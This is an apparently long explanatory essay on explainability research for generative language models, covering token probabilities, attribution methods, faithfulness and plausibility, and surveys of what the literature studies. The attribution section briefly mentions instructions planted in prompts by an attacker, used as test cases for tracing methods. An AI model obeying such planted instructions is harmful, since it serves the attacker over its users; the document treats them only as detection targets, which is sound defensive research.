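# Explainability research on large generative language models: what it covers, what it misses and who takes part

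## What it means to explain a generative language model

A generative language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Researchers in explainability, which many of them call interpretability, try to explain in terms people can understand why a model produced a particular output or how it behaves overall. Some reserve "interpretable" for models simple enough to understand by inspection, but much of the work on language uses the two terms as synonyms. Many of the field's methods date from when a typical language model read a passage and returned one label, such as "positive" or "negative". Explaining an answer that runs to hundreds of tokens is a different problem, partly because the model produces the answer one token at a time.

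### How a model produces text

At each step the model takes in all the text so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Software around the model picks one of them, say "all", and appends it. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text and gives "the" 0.77. The probability of the continuation "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

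The same multiplication works for an answer of any length. If $q$ is the prompt and the answer consists of the tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n$, then

$$P(\text{answer} \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \times \dots \times P(a_n \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) bases an argument about explanation on this formula. Every answer token except the last is both an output of the model and an input to the prediction of every later token.

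The output also depends on how the software picks each token. If it always took the most probable one, the same prompt would always give the same text, but that text tends to be generic and repetitive. Most systems instead draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after sharpening or flattening them with a setting called temperature. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. Users see the effect of random sampling when the same prompt gives different answers. OpenAI (2022) listed this among ChatGPT's limitations in the post that introduced it, along with the fact that a small change of phrasing can change the answer.

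### One label against three hundred tokens

A sentiment classifier might read the product review "The battery is superb, but the screen cracked within a week" and return "negative" with a probability of 0.9. An explanation has to account for one input, one decision and one probability. If the classifier is run again without the word "cracked", the fall in the probability is a reasonable first measure of how much that word mattered.

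A shopper might paste the same review into a chatbot and ask whether to buy the phone. The chatbot replies with a 300-token answer that advises against it, warns about repair costs and suggests waiting for the next model. Writing this answer takes 300 predictions, each of which depends on the tokens before it. Once the first sentence reads "I would avoid this phone", much of the rest follows from that sentence and only indirectly from the review. The exact wording is also largely a matter of chance. If every token had a probability of 0.8, the whole string would have a probability of about $10^{-29}$. A reworded answer with the same advice would have been just as useful to the shopper, so hardly anyone wants to know why the model produced this exact string.

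*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists "What is the prediction?" first among the open difficulties for language models. The prediction could be the score of a single token, the probability of the whole sequence or some overall measure such as whether the answer was correct. The second difficulty is "What is the feature?", since credit could go to tokens, sentences, whole documents or the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's text). A researcher has to settle both questions before computing an explanation.

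The choice of question changes which words get the credit for an output. Nguyen asks a model to translate "The dog is black" into French and gets "Le chien est noir". If the question is what helped the model predict "noir", a large share of the credit goes to "Le chien est", the words it had just written. If the question is which word of the prompt accounts for "noir", the credit goes to "black". In a test on 120 factual questions with answers of up to 16 tokens, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the credit on average and the user's question 25%, with most of the rest going to formatting tokens. Reading those figures as proof that the user's question hardly mattered is a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. The experiment covers only short answers and one scoring method, so the percentages are weak evidence about a 300-token reply, but the same ambiguity exists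 at any length.

A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the outcome, for instance that a bank would have granted a loan had the applicant asked for $16,000 less. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, explain why this approach does not carry over directly to generated text. A generator has no single decision to flip. Older methods mostly treat the input as an unordered set of features, whereas word order and grammar matter in a prompt. A phrase can be deleted, masked or paraphrased, and each choice can lead to a different explanation. Because generation is random, running the same prompt again might also change the outcome. They propose adding a second program that classifies finished answers, then examining how an edit to the prompt shifts the probability of a given class.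 For the phone question, that program would sort answers into "advises buying" and "advises against". This works, but it turns the generator back into a classifier and can explain only properties that the second program detects reliably.

Many of the 300 tokens, such as most instances of "the", need no explanation, but "avoid" in the phone answer does. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) treats choosing which tokens to explain as a research problem in its own right and suggests that people should help choose. The paper also points out that standard methods compute one fixed explanation for one given token. A different random draw produces a different token and therefore a different explanation. As one solution, the paper proposes explaining the model's whole distribution over likely next tokens instead of the single token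 that was drawn.

A generative model can also be used as a classifier. Jurafsky and Martin describe giving the model a sentence followed by "The sentiment of the sentence is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Researchers then have one decision to explain, even for the largest chatbot model, and can apply the older methods with little change. A study can therefore examine a generative model without looking at any text the model generates.

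### What a person might want to know

People who ask why a model gave an answer may be asking quite different questions. Here are five, using the phone answer as an example.

| Question | In the phone example | Where researchers look |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the prompt mattered? | Did the cracked screen drive the advice, or the brand name? | The words of the prompt |
| Which training data mattered? | Does the warning about repair costs go back to particular forum posts? | The documents in the training set |
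| What did the model compute? | Does some internal signal for "damage" influence the verdict? | Activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text |
| Why this answer and not another? | What would have turned "avoid it" into "buy it"? | Pairs of prompts or outputs that differ in one respect |
| How does the model behave in general? | Does it advise against any phone after one report of damage? | Large sets of prompts, or the model as a whole |

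Researchers have methods for all five. Most are post hoc, meaning that researchers apply them after training to a model that wasn't designed to be understandable. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer models that people can read directly where feasible, but note that there is no known way to design a large language model like that, so post-hoc methods are often the only option.

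An answer to one question about a model can be mistaken for an answer to another. For example, a researcher might find that a model's activations reveal the reviewer's gender. This shows that the model encodes gender, but not whether gender affected the advice. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, give this as a reason to report such findings carefully.

They also separate explanations by scope. A local explanation covers a single case, such as one answer to one shopper, while a global explanation covers behaviour across a range of inputs. A physician who uses a model needs to know why it gave a particular answer about a particular patient, whereas a scientist studying a wider phenomenon is better served by a global explanation. Researchers can combine local findings into a global one by measuring how one change affects many individual answers and averaging the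 results, with suitable statistical adjustments.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Suppose the chatbot adds a reason: "I advise against it because the screen cracked within a week." The reason is sensible, and most readers would accept it. But suppose a researcher finds that deleting the remark about the screen doesn't change the advice, while replacing the brand name with another reverses it. The stated reason then had little to do with the output. An explanation citing the brand name would be more accurate, although a shopper might well find it harder to believe.

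In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (NLP is natural language processing), Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the field its usual terms for judging explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong, the judge is arguably worse off than with no explanation.

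Showing that an explanation helps people does not establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that colours the "important" words of an input. It colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon trust the outputs with sensible-looking colours and make better decisions, yet the colours reflect nothing about how the model reached any of those outputs. Asking people to rate faithfulness directly also fails, because anyone who could tell how the model worked would not need the explanation.

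Explanations probably can't be perfectly faithful, because they simplify what the model did and will misdescribe it for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to assess how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, rather than look for a single counterexample that disqualifies it. This seems right for generated text in particular, where a method might explain the first sentence of an answer well and the tenth badly.

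Researchers disagree about whether explanations should aim to be plausible. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as a goal of the explainer, comparable to persuasion, and concludes that pursuing it in AI explanations is an ethical issue. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) counts it as a legitimate aim alongside faithfulness and adds a third, utility, meaning whether the explanation helps a person do what they set out to do. A faithful explanation may not be useful. For example, "The answer depended on the review" is true of the phone advice but does not help the shopper. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue more generally that an explanation may be correct but too coarse to give any insight.

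Calderon and Reichart distinguish between extracting an insight from a model and communicating it to someone. Their example is SHAP, a popular technique that divides a prediction among the parts of the input. Computing the SHAP scores is an interpretability method. It becomes an explanation when someone selects the scores that matter, displays them and tells the reader how to interpret them. They observe that most NLP research deals with extraction. Long outputs make communication harder. With a prompt of 60 tokens and an answer of 300, a full set of scores from prompt to answer has 18,000 entries, before counting the influence of the answer's own tokens on one another. An ordinary user won't read a table that long, even if it is faithful to the model.

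### From BERT to agents

Encoder models such as BERT, which Google introduced in 2018, shaped many of these methods. BERT learns to fill in hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides. It does not write text, and developers often used it to build classifiers like the one that labelled the phone review. The GPT models are decoders, which generate text by predicting each token from the ones before it.

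Both types were available in the same years. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes 2018 to 2021 as the period when BERT, its variants and the first GPT models took over translation, summarisation and text classification. Open-ended conversation remained a weak point until the end of 2022. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used a GPT-3.5 series model, as a free research preview. By July 2026 OpenAI was reporting more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In early December it reported more than 1.2 billion weekly active users at a press briefing on personal AI agents, covered in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

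An agent is a system in which the model also takes actions, such as searching the web or running a program, and then continues from the results. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) describes the basic arrangement, in which software around the model runs a search and inserts the retrieved text into the prompt. An agent that shops for a phone might read forty reviews, write itself a plan, discard half of it and place an order. By then its input includes the user's request, the operator's instructions, strangers' web pages and much of its own earlier writing. An explanation may have to account for a purchase that no single token caused.

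In 2020, a method that showed which words produced a BERT classifier's label covered everything that classifier did. To keep pace, research has to cover as much of what today's systems do. That requires studying decoder models on outputs as long and open-ended as those people get from them, in the languages people use, and with access to the systems companies deploy.

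## How much research there is and what it covers

Critics who say that explainability research has fallen behind language models may mean that there are too few papers, that the papers study models that are too old or too small, or that they answer the wrong questions about today's systems. Each complaint needs its own evidence, since a field can publish more every year and still study the wrong models. Several groups of researchers have counted the literature, mostly up to 2024 and in a few cases into 2025, so their figures don't cover research in late 2026.

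### How researchers count the papers

Calderon and Reichart searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for dozens of phrases such as "NLP interpretability" and "explaining LLMs" (large language models). They kept the 14,676 papers whose title or abstract contained at least one word about language technology and one about explanation. They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to check from each title and abstract whether the paper dealt with an interpretability method for text, and to label its field, method and several other properties. They ran the model three times per paper and used the majority answer. This left 2,009 papers from 2015 to 2024, with 1,495 from NLP and computer science and 514 from other fields. Each year in the data runs from June to June, so "2024" ends in the middle of that year.

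One of the two authors then labelled 100 papers by hand. Of the papers that Gemini had kept, 96% were relevant, and the human and machine labels for the method agreed 92% of the time. Agreement on scope (whether an explanation is local or global) was only 81%, although the main text reports agreement above 90% for every property. The authors don't report how many relevant papers Gemini rejected. It rejected more than 12,000 papers, so even a small error rate could have excluded many relevant ones.

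Moshkovitz and colleagues screened abstracts from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine-learning conferences, for "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" and "interpretable". They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to select the 617 papers whose authors claimed mainly to study explainability, and to answer 20 true-or-false questions about each. The questions cover what authors claim to have done, not whether they did it well. The paper gives the period as 2023 and 2024, but its detailed results include ICLR 2025.

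The team checked 25 of the model's 12,340 answers and agreed with 22 of them, or 88%. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The main percentages are also unweighted averages across six conferences, so a conference with few relevant papers counts as much as one with many. I would therefore trust a gap between 77% and 11%, but not one between 19% and 18%.

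Two other reviews relied more on human readers. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, collected 337 studies of what language models know about syntax, with a cut-off of 31 July 2025. They recorded 32 facts about each study, 28 of them entirely by hand. They checked two of the machine-assisted items on 50 papers and found them 97% and 93% accurate. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2025), in *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models*, searched up to February 2025, screened 721 candidates by hand and kept 226. They describe their survey as representative, not exhaustive.

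All these counts depend on the words that authors use. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes this problem for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computation inside a model. A search for that phrase alone returned work on mechanistic explanation unrelated to AI, while adding "neural networks" to the search excluded relevant papers. Many researchers on the topic may also not know that the name applies to their work. Keyword counts are better for tracking how a body of papers changes than for estimating how many papers exist.

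### The number of papers

Calderon and Reichart report that the number of interpretability papers doubled after large language models arrived, which gives little support to the complaint that there are too few. Within NLP, the share of interpretability papers that used a large language model rose from 2.5% in 2022 to 27.6% in 2023 and 66.7% in 2024. In other fields the share was lower, but it also rose, from 18.2% in 2023 to 50.7% in 2024.

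Moshkovitz and colleagues ran their procedure on the 1,978 papers accepted at ACL 2025, the main NLP conference, and identified 108 (about 5.5%) as related to explainability. At CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, they identified 79 of 2,871 (just under 3%). The ACL figure is probably low, because the screen excludes abstracts that mention "probing" or "analysing" a model but contain none of the four keywords.

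Whether one paper in eighteen is enough depends on how much study each new model needs, which a count of papers doesn't measure. It would help to know whether explainability research is growing faster or slower than research on language models in general, but none of these reviews compares the two.

More papers would not necessarily mean better understanding. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that the gap could widen as models grow.

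### The methods researchers use

Input attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output, was the most common method in NLP throughout the decade. Its share of papers fell from about 45% in 2017 to about 30% in 2024, by Calderon and Reichart's count. Over the same period, natural-language explanations, in which a model states reasons in words, rose from about 10% to about 25%. Mechanistic interpretability and probing each made up 11% of NLP papers across the whole period. In probing, researchers train a small classifier to read some property from a model's activations.

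The choice of method differs sharply between papers that use a large language model and papers that don't. These are the shares among NLP papers from 2023 and 2024:

| Method | Papers without a large language model | Papers with one |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution, other than LIME and SHAP | 37.4% | 19.4% |
| LIME and SHAP | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| Natural-language explanations | 10.9% | 30.8% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 10.6% | 15.2% |
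| Probing | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| Self-explaining models | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 3.4% | 4.3% |

LIME, like SHAP, is a popular off-the-shelf attribution tool. It explains a single prediction by fitting a much simpler model to the original model's behaviour on similar inputs.

Natural-language explanations have surely become more common partly because they are convenient, since anyone who can type a prompt can ask a chatbot for its reasons. Researchers were also adapting to the new models. As Calderon and Reichart point out, a written explanation can address a whole generated text, which many older methods can't do. Calderon and Reichart still find the rapid adoption concerning, because researchers continue to dispute whether such explanations are reliable.

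At ACL 2025, 8.9% of the explainability papers were mainly about input attribution and 26.8% were mainly about mechanistic interpretability. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier series because the two counts use different categories. Calderon and Reichart gave every paper one main method, whereas Moshkovitz and colleagues assessed each topic separately and included only papers with certain words in the abstract. Some of the apparent one-year drop in attribution must come from these differences in how papers were classified and selected.

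Mechanistic interpretability makes up a growing share of explainability papers when the same procedure is used for both years. Its share rose from 20% to 30% at ICLR between 2024 and 2025. Between 2023 and 2024, it rose from 8% to 17% at ICML and from 18% to 23% at NeurIPS. Data attribution, which traces outputs to training examples, averaged under 3% across the three conferences, even though where an answer came from is one of the obvious questions to ask about a chatbot.

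### The models they study

The figure of 66.7% depends on what counts as a large language model. Calderon and Reichart first used Gemini to decide, but it often classified BERT as one, so they searched abstracts for terms such as "LLM", "GPT4", "ChatGPT", "Gemini" and "Llama" instead. This method would exclude a study of GPT-2 whose abstract uses none of the search terms, but could include a study that used ChatGPT only to write explanations for a small classifier. It also doesn't identify whether a study examined text that the model had generated.

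Graichen and colleagues found that research on syntax relies much more on older models. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results in their database, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Of the studies, 59% cover only encoder models such as BERT, 28% cover only generative models, and 13% compare the two.

These figures probably overstate how far research in general lags behind. The database covers studies from 2018 onwards, and the yearly number peaked in 2022, so papers written before ChatGPT make up much of the total. Generative models dominate the studies from later years. The database also includes papers found through the references of six earlier reviews, a method that likely favoured older work.

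Another reason for caution is that typical tests of syntax don't need a frontier model. They compare the probabilities a model gives to sentences such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". BERT was available early, performed well and suited many research questions, so a linguist who uses it in 2025 may be making a sensible choice. That choice would be harder to defend in a study of why a chatbot gave someone medical advice.

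*Modelpedia* (2026), an automated catalogue of findings about AI models, gives a more recent picture of which models researchers study. It used an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, to extract 1,026 findings from papers accepted at ICLR in 2024 and 2025. Among language models, researchers most often studied Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Mistral's models. The catalogue isn't limited to explainability, and it covers only the roughly 15% of papers that a scoring program ranked as most relevant. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed the findings as a check, it disagreed with about 20% of the records on which measurement was central but rejected none of the findings, so the real error rate is unclear.

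None of these counts includes papers published in 2026, and none shows the range of model sizes across the literature or how many papers study agents. The evidence on model size comes from surveys and individual papers. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers could use sparse autoencoders on models at the scale of a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few learned features. Their report doesn't show which model sizes researchers usually study.

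Some new work uses much smaller models. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) ran three of its tasks on GPT-2 small, a model of about 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. The paper tests methods for finding circuits, which are sets of internal components that together perform a task. It uses GPT-2 small because earlier research supplies reference circuits to compare the results with. Other tasks use tiny models built so that the correct internal computation is known in advance, which is not the case for any commercial chatbot.

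The age and size of the models studied matter less if findings carry over to other models. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field has no clear principles for deciding whether they do. He studied attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. He tracked heads that attend to the previous token through the training of small models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Across copies of a model trained from different random starting points, these heads developed along very similar curves, but their positions inside the model were less consistent. In larger models, they appeared earlier in training and became stronger. A finding about how such a component develops may therefore carry over to another model even if the component is in a different place.

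*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) found, across six models and three types of circuit, that the design of the attention mechanism predicted a circuit's shape better than the number of parameters did. In models with grouped-query attention, a design meant to make models more efficient to run, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, and removing those heads broke the behaviour cleanly. In models with the older multi-head design, which GPT-2 uses, circuits were spread out and harder to disrupt. Six models is a small sample, but if the pattern holds, results from GPT-2 could mislead researchers about newer models of any size. It would also mean that some newer models are easier to study.

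The complaint that researchers study old models is fair for work on syntax and for part of the work on circuits. It is much weaker for NLP interpretability as a whole, where most papers were about large language models by 2024. The complaint that researchers study small models may well apply more broadly, but no one has counted how many papers do so.

### The languages they study

In the syntax database, 91% of articles test English and 69% test only English. Graichen and colleagues searched in English, so they probably missed some work published in other languages, though they also followed references regardless of language.

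Resck and colleagues set out to cover the rest. Their search terms included the name of every language with more than a million speakers. They classed a language as low-resource if it makes up at most 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. About 18 of the 226 papers (8%) cover such languages, which include Tamil and Basque. Among the papers on better-resourced languages, 30% involve Chinese, 16% German and 10% French.

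The work on low-resource languages is also less ambitious. Researchers typically apply LIME or SHAP to a task such as detecting hate speech in Roman Urdu or Sindhi, and publish in a less prominent venue. Exceptions include a study that altered inputs to look for nationality bias in several languages, among them Maori and Basque. Even for the major languages, most researchers apply methods designed for English and treat the language as one more test set. Few study features that English lacks, such as the tones of Mandarin.

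Findings from English may not hold for other languages, because models don't process all languages the same way. Resck and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal representations of other languages move closer to those of English in its middle layers, and that some neurons respond to particular languages. Testing an explanation only in English could miss both effects.

Models also make more mistakes in the languages that explainability research neglects. Graichen and colleagues analysed accuracy scores for 113 languages, using a scale that ranks languages by the digital data and tools available for them. Accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher with each step up the scale.

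### The questions they ask

Moshkovitz and colleagues found that authors set out to build a new method in 77% of the machine-learning papers. About 56% of papers reported a test of faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study and only 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability. About 20% emphasised theory, though the theory usually dealt with side issues.

| Authors' claims | Machine-learning conferences | ACL 2025 |
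|---|---|---|
| New method as the main contribution | 77% | 66% |
| Formal mathematical definition | 11% | 4% |
| Test of faithfulness | 56% | 55% |
| Study with users | 11% | 20% |
| Application to language | 26% | 77% |
| Application to vision | 46% | 13% |

The 11% figure for definitions comes from a strict test. Gemini was asked whether each paper contained a formal mathematical definition of what interpretability or explainability entails, so a paper could state exactly what its attribution scores measure and still get a "no". Moshkovitz and colleagues say that a problem statement need not be purely mathematical as long as it makes clear what someone is explaining and to whom. Some of the other 89% may therefore have had a clear aim.

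The gap between vision and language also changed during the period. Language applications appeared in 11% of the explainability papers at ICML 2023, 32% at ICML 2024 and 34% at ICLR 2025. The average of 26% is therefore lower than language's share by the end.

Half of the machine-learning papers claimed to mainly study models that are interpretable by construction, compared with 30% of ACL papers. Researchers don't know how to build a large language model that way, and much of this work may therefore be of little help in explaining one. The figure of one half is approximate because the accuracy check was small.

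Few studies test causes, although chatbot users often want to know what made the model give an answer. Finding out usually requires changing something and observing the effect. Calderon and Reichart found causal methods in 5.2% of NLP interpretability papers. Graichen and colleagues found that 19% of studies in the syntax literature intervened on the model. Most findings in *Modelpedia* rest on correlations. The three reviews define causal evidence differently, so the percentages are not comparable, but all three sets of authors consider such evidence too rare.

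Explanations based on concepts are even rarer, appearing in about 2% of the papers in Calderon and Reichart's corpus. A concept might be "damage to the phone", as opposed to the individual words of a review. Calderon and Reichart argue that ordinary users would find such explanations easier to follow, especially when the input is long.

These results partly support the complaint that researchers ask the wrong questions, but they don't establish it. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research that aims at a scientific understanding of model internals, for which user studies may be irrelevant. The growth of natural-language explanations also suggests that many researchers care about generated text. Most importantly, none of the counts shows whether a paper explains a label, a single token or a 300-token answer. To find out, someone would have to check recent papers for what output each one explains,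 how long that output is and which model generated it.

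## Tracing generated text to the prompt and the training data

The simplest form of input attribution scores each part of the input by how far the probability of the output falls without it. For a classifier with input $x$ and label $y$, the leave-one-out score of part $i$ is

$$s_i = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without that part. If the sentiment classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 for the whole phone review and 0.4 without the word "cracked", that word scores 0.5.

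### From a label to an answer

For generated text, most methods track the log-probability of the answer that the model actually wrote. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, score a part of the prompt by how much this log-probability falls without it. For a prompt $q$ and answer tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the score is

$$s_i = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left[ \log P(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log P(a_t \mid q_{\setminus i}, a_{<t}) \right],$$

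where $a_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $t$. The logarithms turn a product of 300 probabilities into a sum. A score of 2.3 means that the answer is about ten times less likely without part $i$.

In both runs, software feeds the model the original answer instead of having it write a new one, and records the probability of each token. The score therefore measures support for that exact string. If the model would have given the same advice in other words, a phrase can score highly without having affected the advice.

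Often a user cares about only one sentence of the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) handles this by summing over only that sentence's tokens and leaving the earlier part of the answer in place. The earlier text can then reduce the influence attributed to the prompt, as in Nguyen's translation example.

### One answer, several explanations

Suppose the shopper adds "my budget is tight" to the review, and the chatbot replies, "Avoid this phone. Repairs cost too much." The table gives invented log-probabilities for these two sentences and for two openings the chatbot did not write.

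| Text | Full prompt | Without the cracked screen | Without the tight budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Avoid this phone." | −1.0 | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| "Repairs cost too much." | −2.0 | −2.5 | −5.0 |
| "Buy this phone." | −3.0 | −0.8 | −2.9 |
| "Insure this phone." | −4.0 | −5.5 | −2.0 |

For "Avoid this phone", the screen scores 2.0 and the budget 0.2. For "Repairs cost too much", the budget scores 3.0 and the screen 0.5. Added up over the whole answer, the budget scores 3.2 and the screen 2.5, although the budget contributed almost nothing to the verdict.

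Contrastive attribution explains why a model produced one output and not another. It takes the leave-one-out score for the actual output $a$ and subtracts the score for an alternative $b$:

$$s_i^{*} = \left[\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(a \mid q_{\setminus i})\right] - \left[\log P(b \mid q) - \log P(b \mid q_{\setminus i})\right].$$

Even for a three-word sentence, the phrase that mattered most depends on the alternative sentence. When the alternative is "Buy this phone", the screen scores 2.0 − (−2.2) = 4.2 and the budget 0.3. When it is "Insure this phone", the budget scores 2.2 and the screen only 0.5, because a crack is a reason both to insure a phone and to avoid it.

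*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) developed this approach for next-word prediction. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking", and ordinary attribution methods usually credit this mostly to "from". That word explains why the verb ends in "-ing", but not why the verb is "barking". Comparing "barking" with "crying" identifies "dog" as the important word, and comparing it with "walking" identifies "stop".

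The researchers also tested sentence pairs in which a rule of English grammar determines which word should matter. Contrastive scores beat random scores in most cases, while ordinary scores did not always do so. The models had 1.5 and 2.7 billion parameters, and each test concerned a single word. Chatbot users are more likely to want a comparison between two whole answers, which requires someone to write the second answer.

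### Phrases that overlap or work together

Leave-one-out fails when two parts of a prompt are each enough to produce the answer. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt with a genuine sentence saying that the second season of the series *Andor* starts on April 22, 2025, and a planted instruction to output that date. Removing either one changes little because the other still produces the answer, so both get scores near zero.

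Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by measuring what each part adds to every possible combination of the others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{R \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(R \cup \{i\}) - v(R)\right].$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ parts of the prompt, and $v(R)$ is the probability of the answer when the prompt contains only the parts in $R$. The fraction makes the sum an average over every order of adding the parts one by one. Suppose $v$ is 1 when at least one of the two *Andor* texts is present and 0 otherwise. The text added first raises $v$ by 1, and the other leaves it unchanged. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each text's average contribution is 0.5.

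An average can also hide a part of the prompt that matters only in combination with another. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, "Alice is taller than Bob" does little to support the answer "Alice is taller than Charlie" until "Bob is taller than Charlie" is in the prompt. Their method therefore averages only the largest increases, for example the top 20%, which makes rare but decisive combinations easier to find. Unlike Shapley values, however, the resulting scores don't add up to the total effect.

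Another option is to report the combinations of inputs themselves. *SPEX* (2025) searches for groups of inputs with a joint effect and assumes that only a few groups matter. It can handle about 1,000 inputs, up from about 20 for earlier methods of this kind. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on closed models such as GPT-4o mini.

Like LIME, ContextCite fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the language model's behaviour. It deletes random sets of sentences from the prompt, records the probability $p$ of the original answer each time, and then fits

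$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + \dots + w_d v_d,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The weights $w_i$ are the attribution scores. The fitting procedure, called the lasso, pushes most weights to zero. This suits answers that depend on only a few sentences, and in one example 32 random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients and attention weights in tests on summaries and question answering with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. When an attacker had planted an instruction in the prompt, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. The weighted sum that ContextCite uses can't fully represent a case in which either of two sentences is enough on its own to produce the output.

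### Gradients

Gradient methods score tokens without deleting any. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient measures how quickly the log-probability of the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. One forward and one backward pass give scores for every token in the prompt. This is fast but less accurate, since the effect of a tiny change may not predict the effect of removing a word.

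*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second derivatives, which capture how the gradient changes. In one of its experiments, the model reads a paragraph and a question, and HETA explains only the first token of the answer, a much smaller task than explaining a 300-token reply.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores how much prompt tokens contribute to an entire response. It runs the model once on the real prompt and once with a neutral marker in place of every prompt token under study. At each step of the computation, it uses the average slope between the two runs instead of the slope at one point. For the function $a^2$, moving from 1 to 3 raises the output by 8. The slope at 3 is 6, which over a distance of 2 predicts a rise of 12. The average slope is 4, which gives exactly 8. The token scores therefore add up to the full change in the response's log-probability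 between the two runs, and a negative score marks a token that made the response less likely. Where two quantities change together, the method splits their joint effect equally, which is a convention, and a different one would produce different scores.

Some recent comparisons still don't involve generated text. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) preferred a gradient method to SHAP and attention weights, but tested all three on a sentiment classifier that used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Kancharla also judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words could plausibly have influenced the prediction, which is close to measuring plausibility.

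### Long prompts

The table shows how many model runs the methods need to explain one answer, where $n$ is the number of parts in the prompt.

| Method | Runs | 100 parts | 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ | 101 | 1,001 |
| Shapley values, exact | $2^n$ | about $10^{30}$ | about $10^{301}$ |
| Shapley values, 100 random orders | about $100n$ | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Surrogate with 32 deletions | 32 | 32 | 32 |
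| DeltaTrace | 2 forward, 1 backward | 3 | 3 |

The surrogate may need more deletions as the number of relevant sentences grows. For leave-one-out, doubling the number of sentences doubles the number of runs and makes each run about twice as long, so the total computation roughly quadruples. Longer answers add much less computation, because a single run gives the probabilities of all 300 answer tokens. However, each alternative answer in a contrastive explanation needs its own runs.

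Liu and colleagues speed up leave-one-out in several ways. They reuse computation from the part of the prompt before each deletion, which saves about half the work. They delete whole paragraphs first, then examine sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. They also use a smaller model from the same family to score the answer of a 70-billion-parameter model. Together, these methods can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. The tests used questions with supporting documents, where the evidence usually sits in a few places. A small model might be a poorer substitute for the larger one when the answer is advice that draws on the whole prompt.

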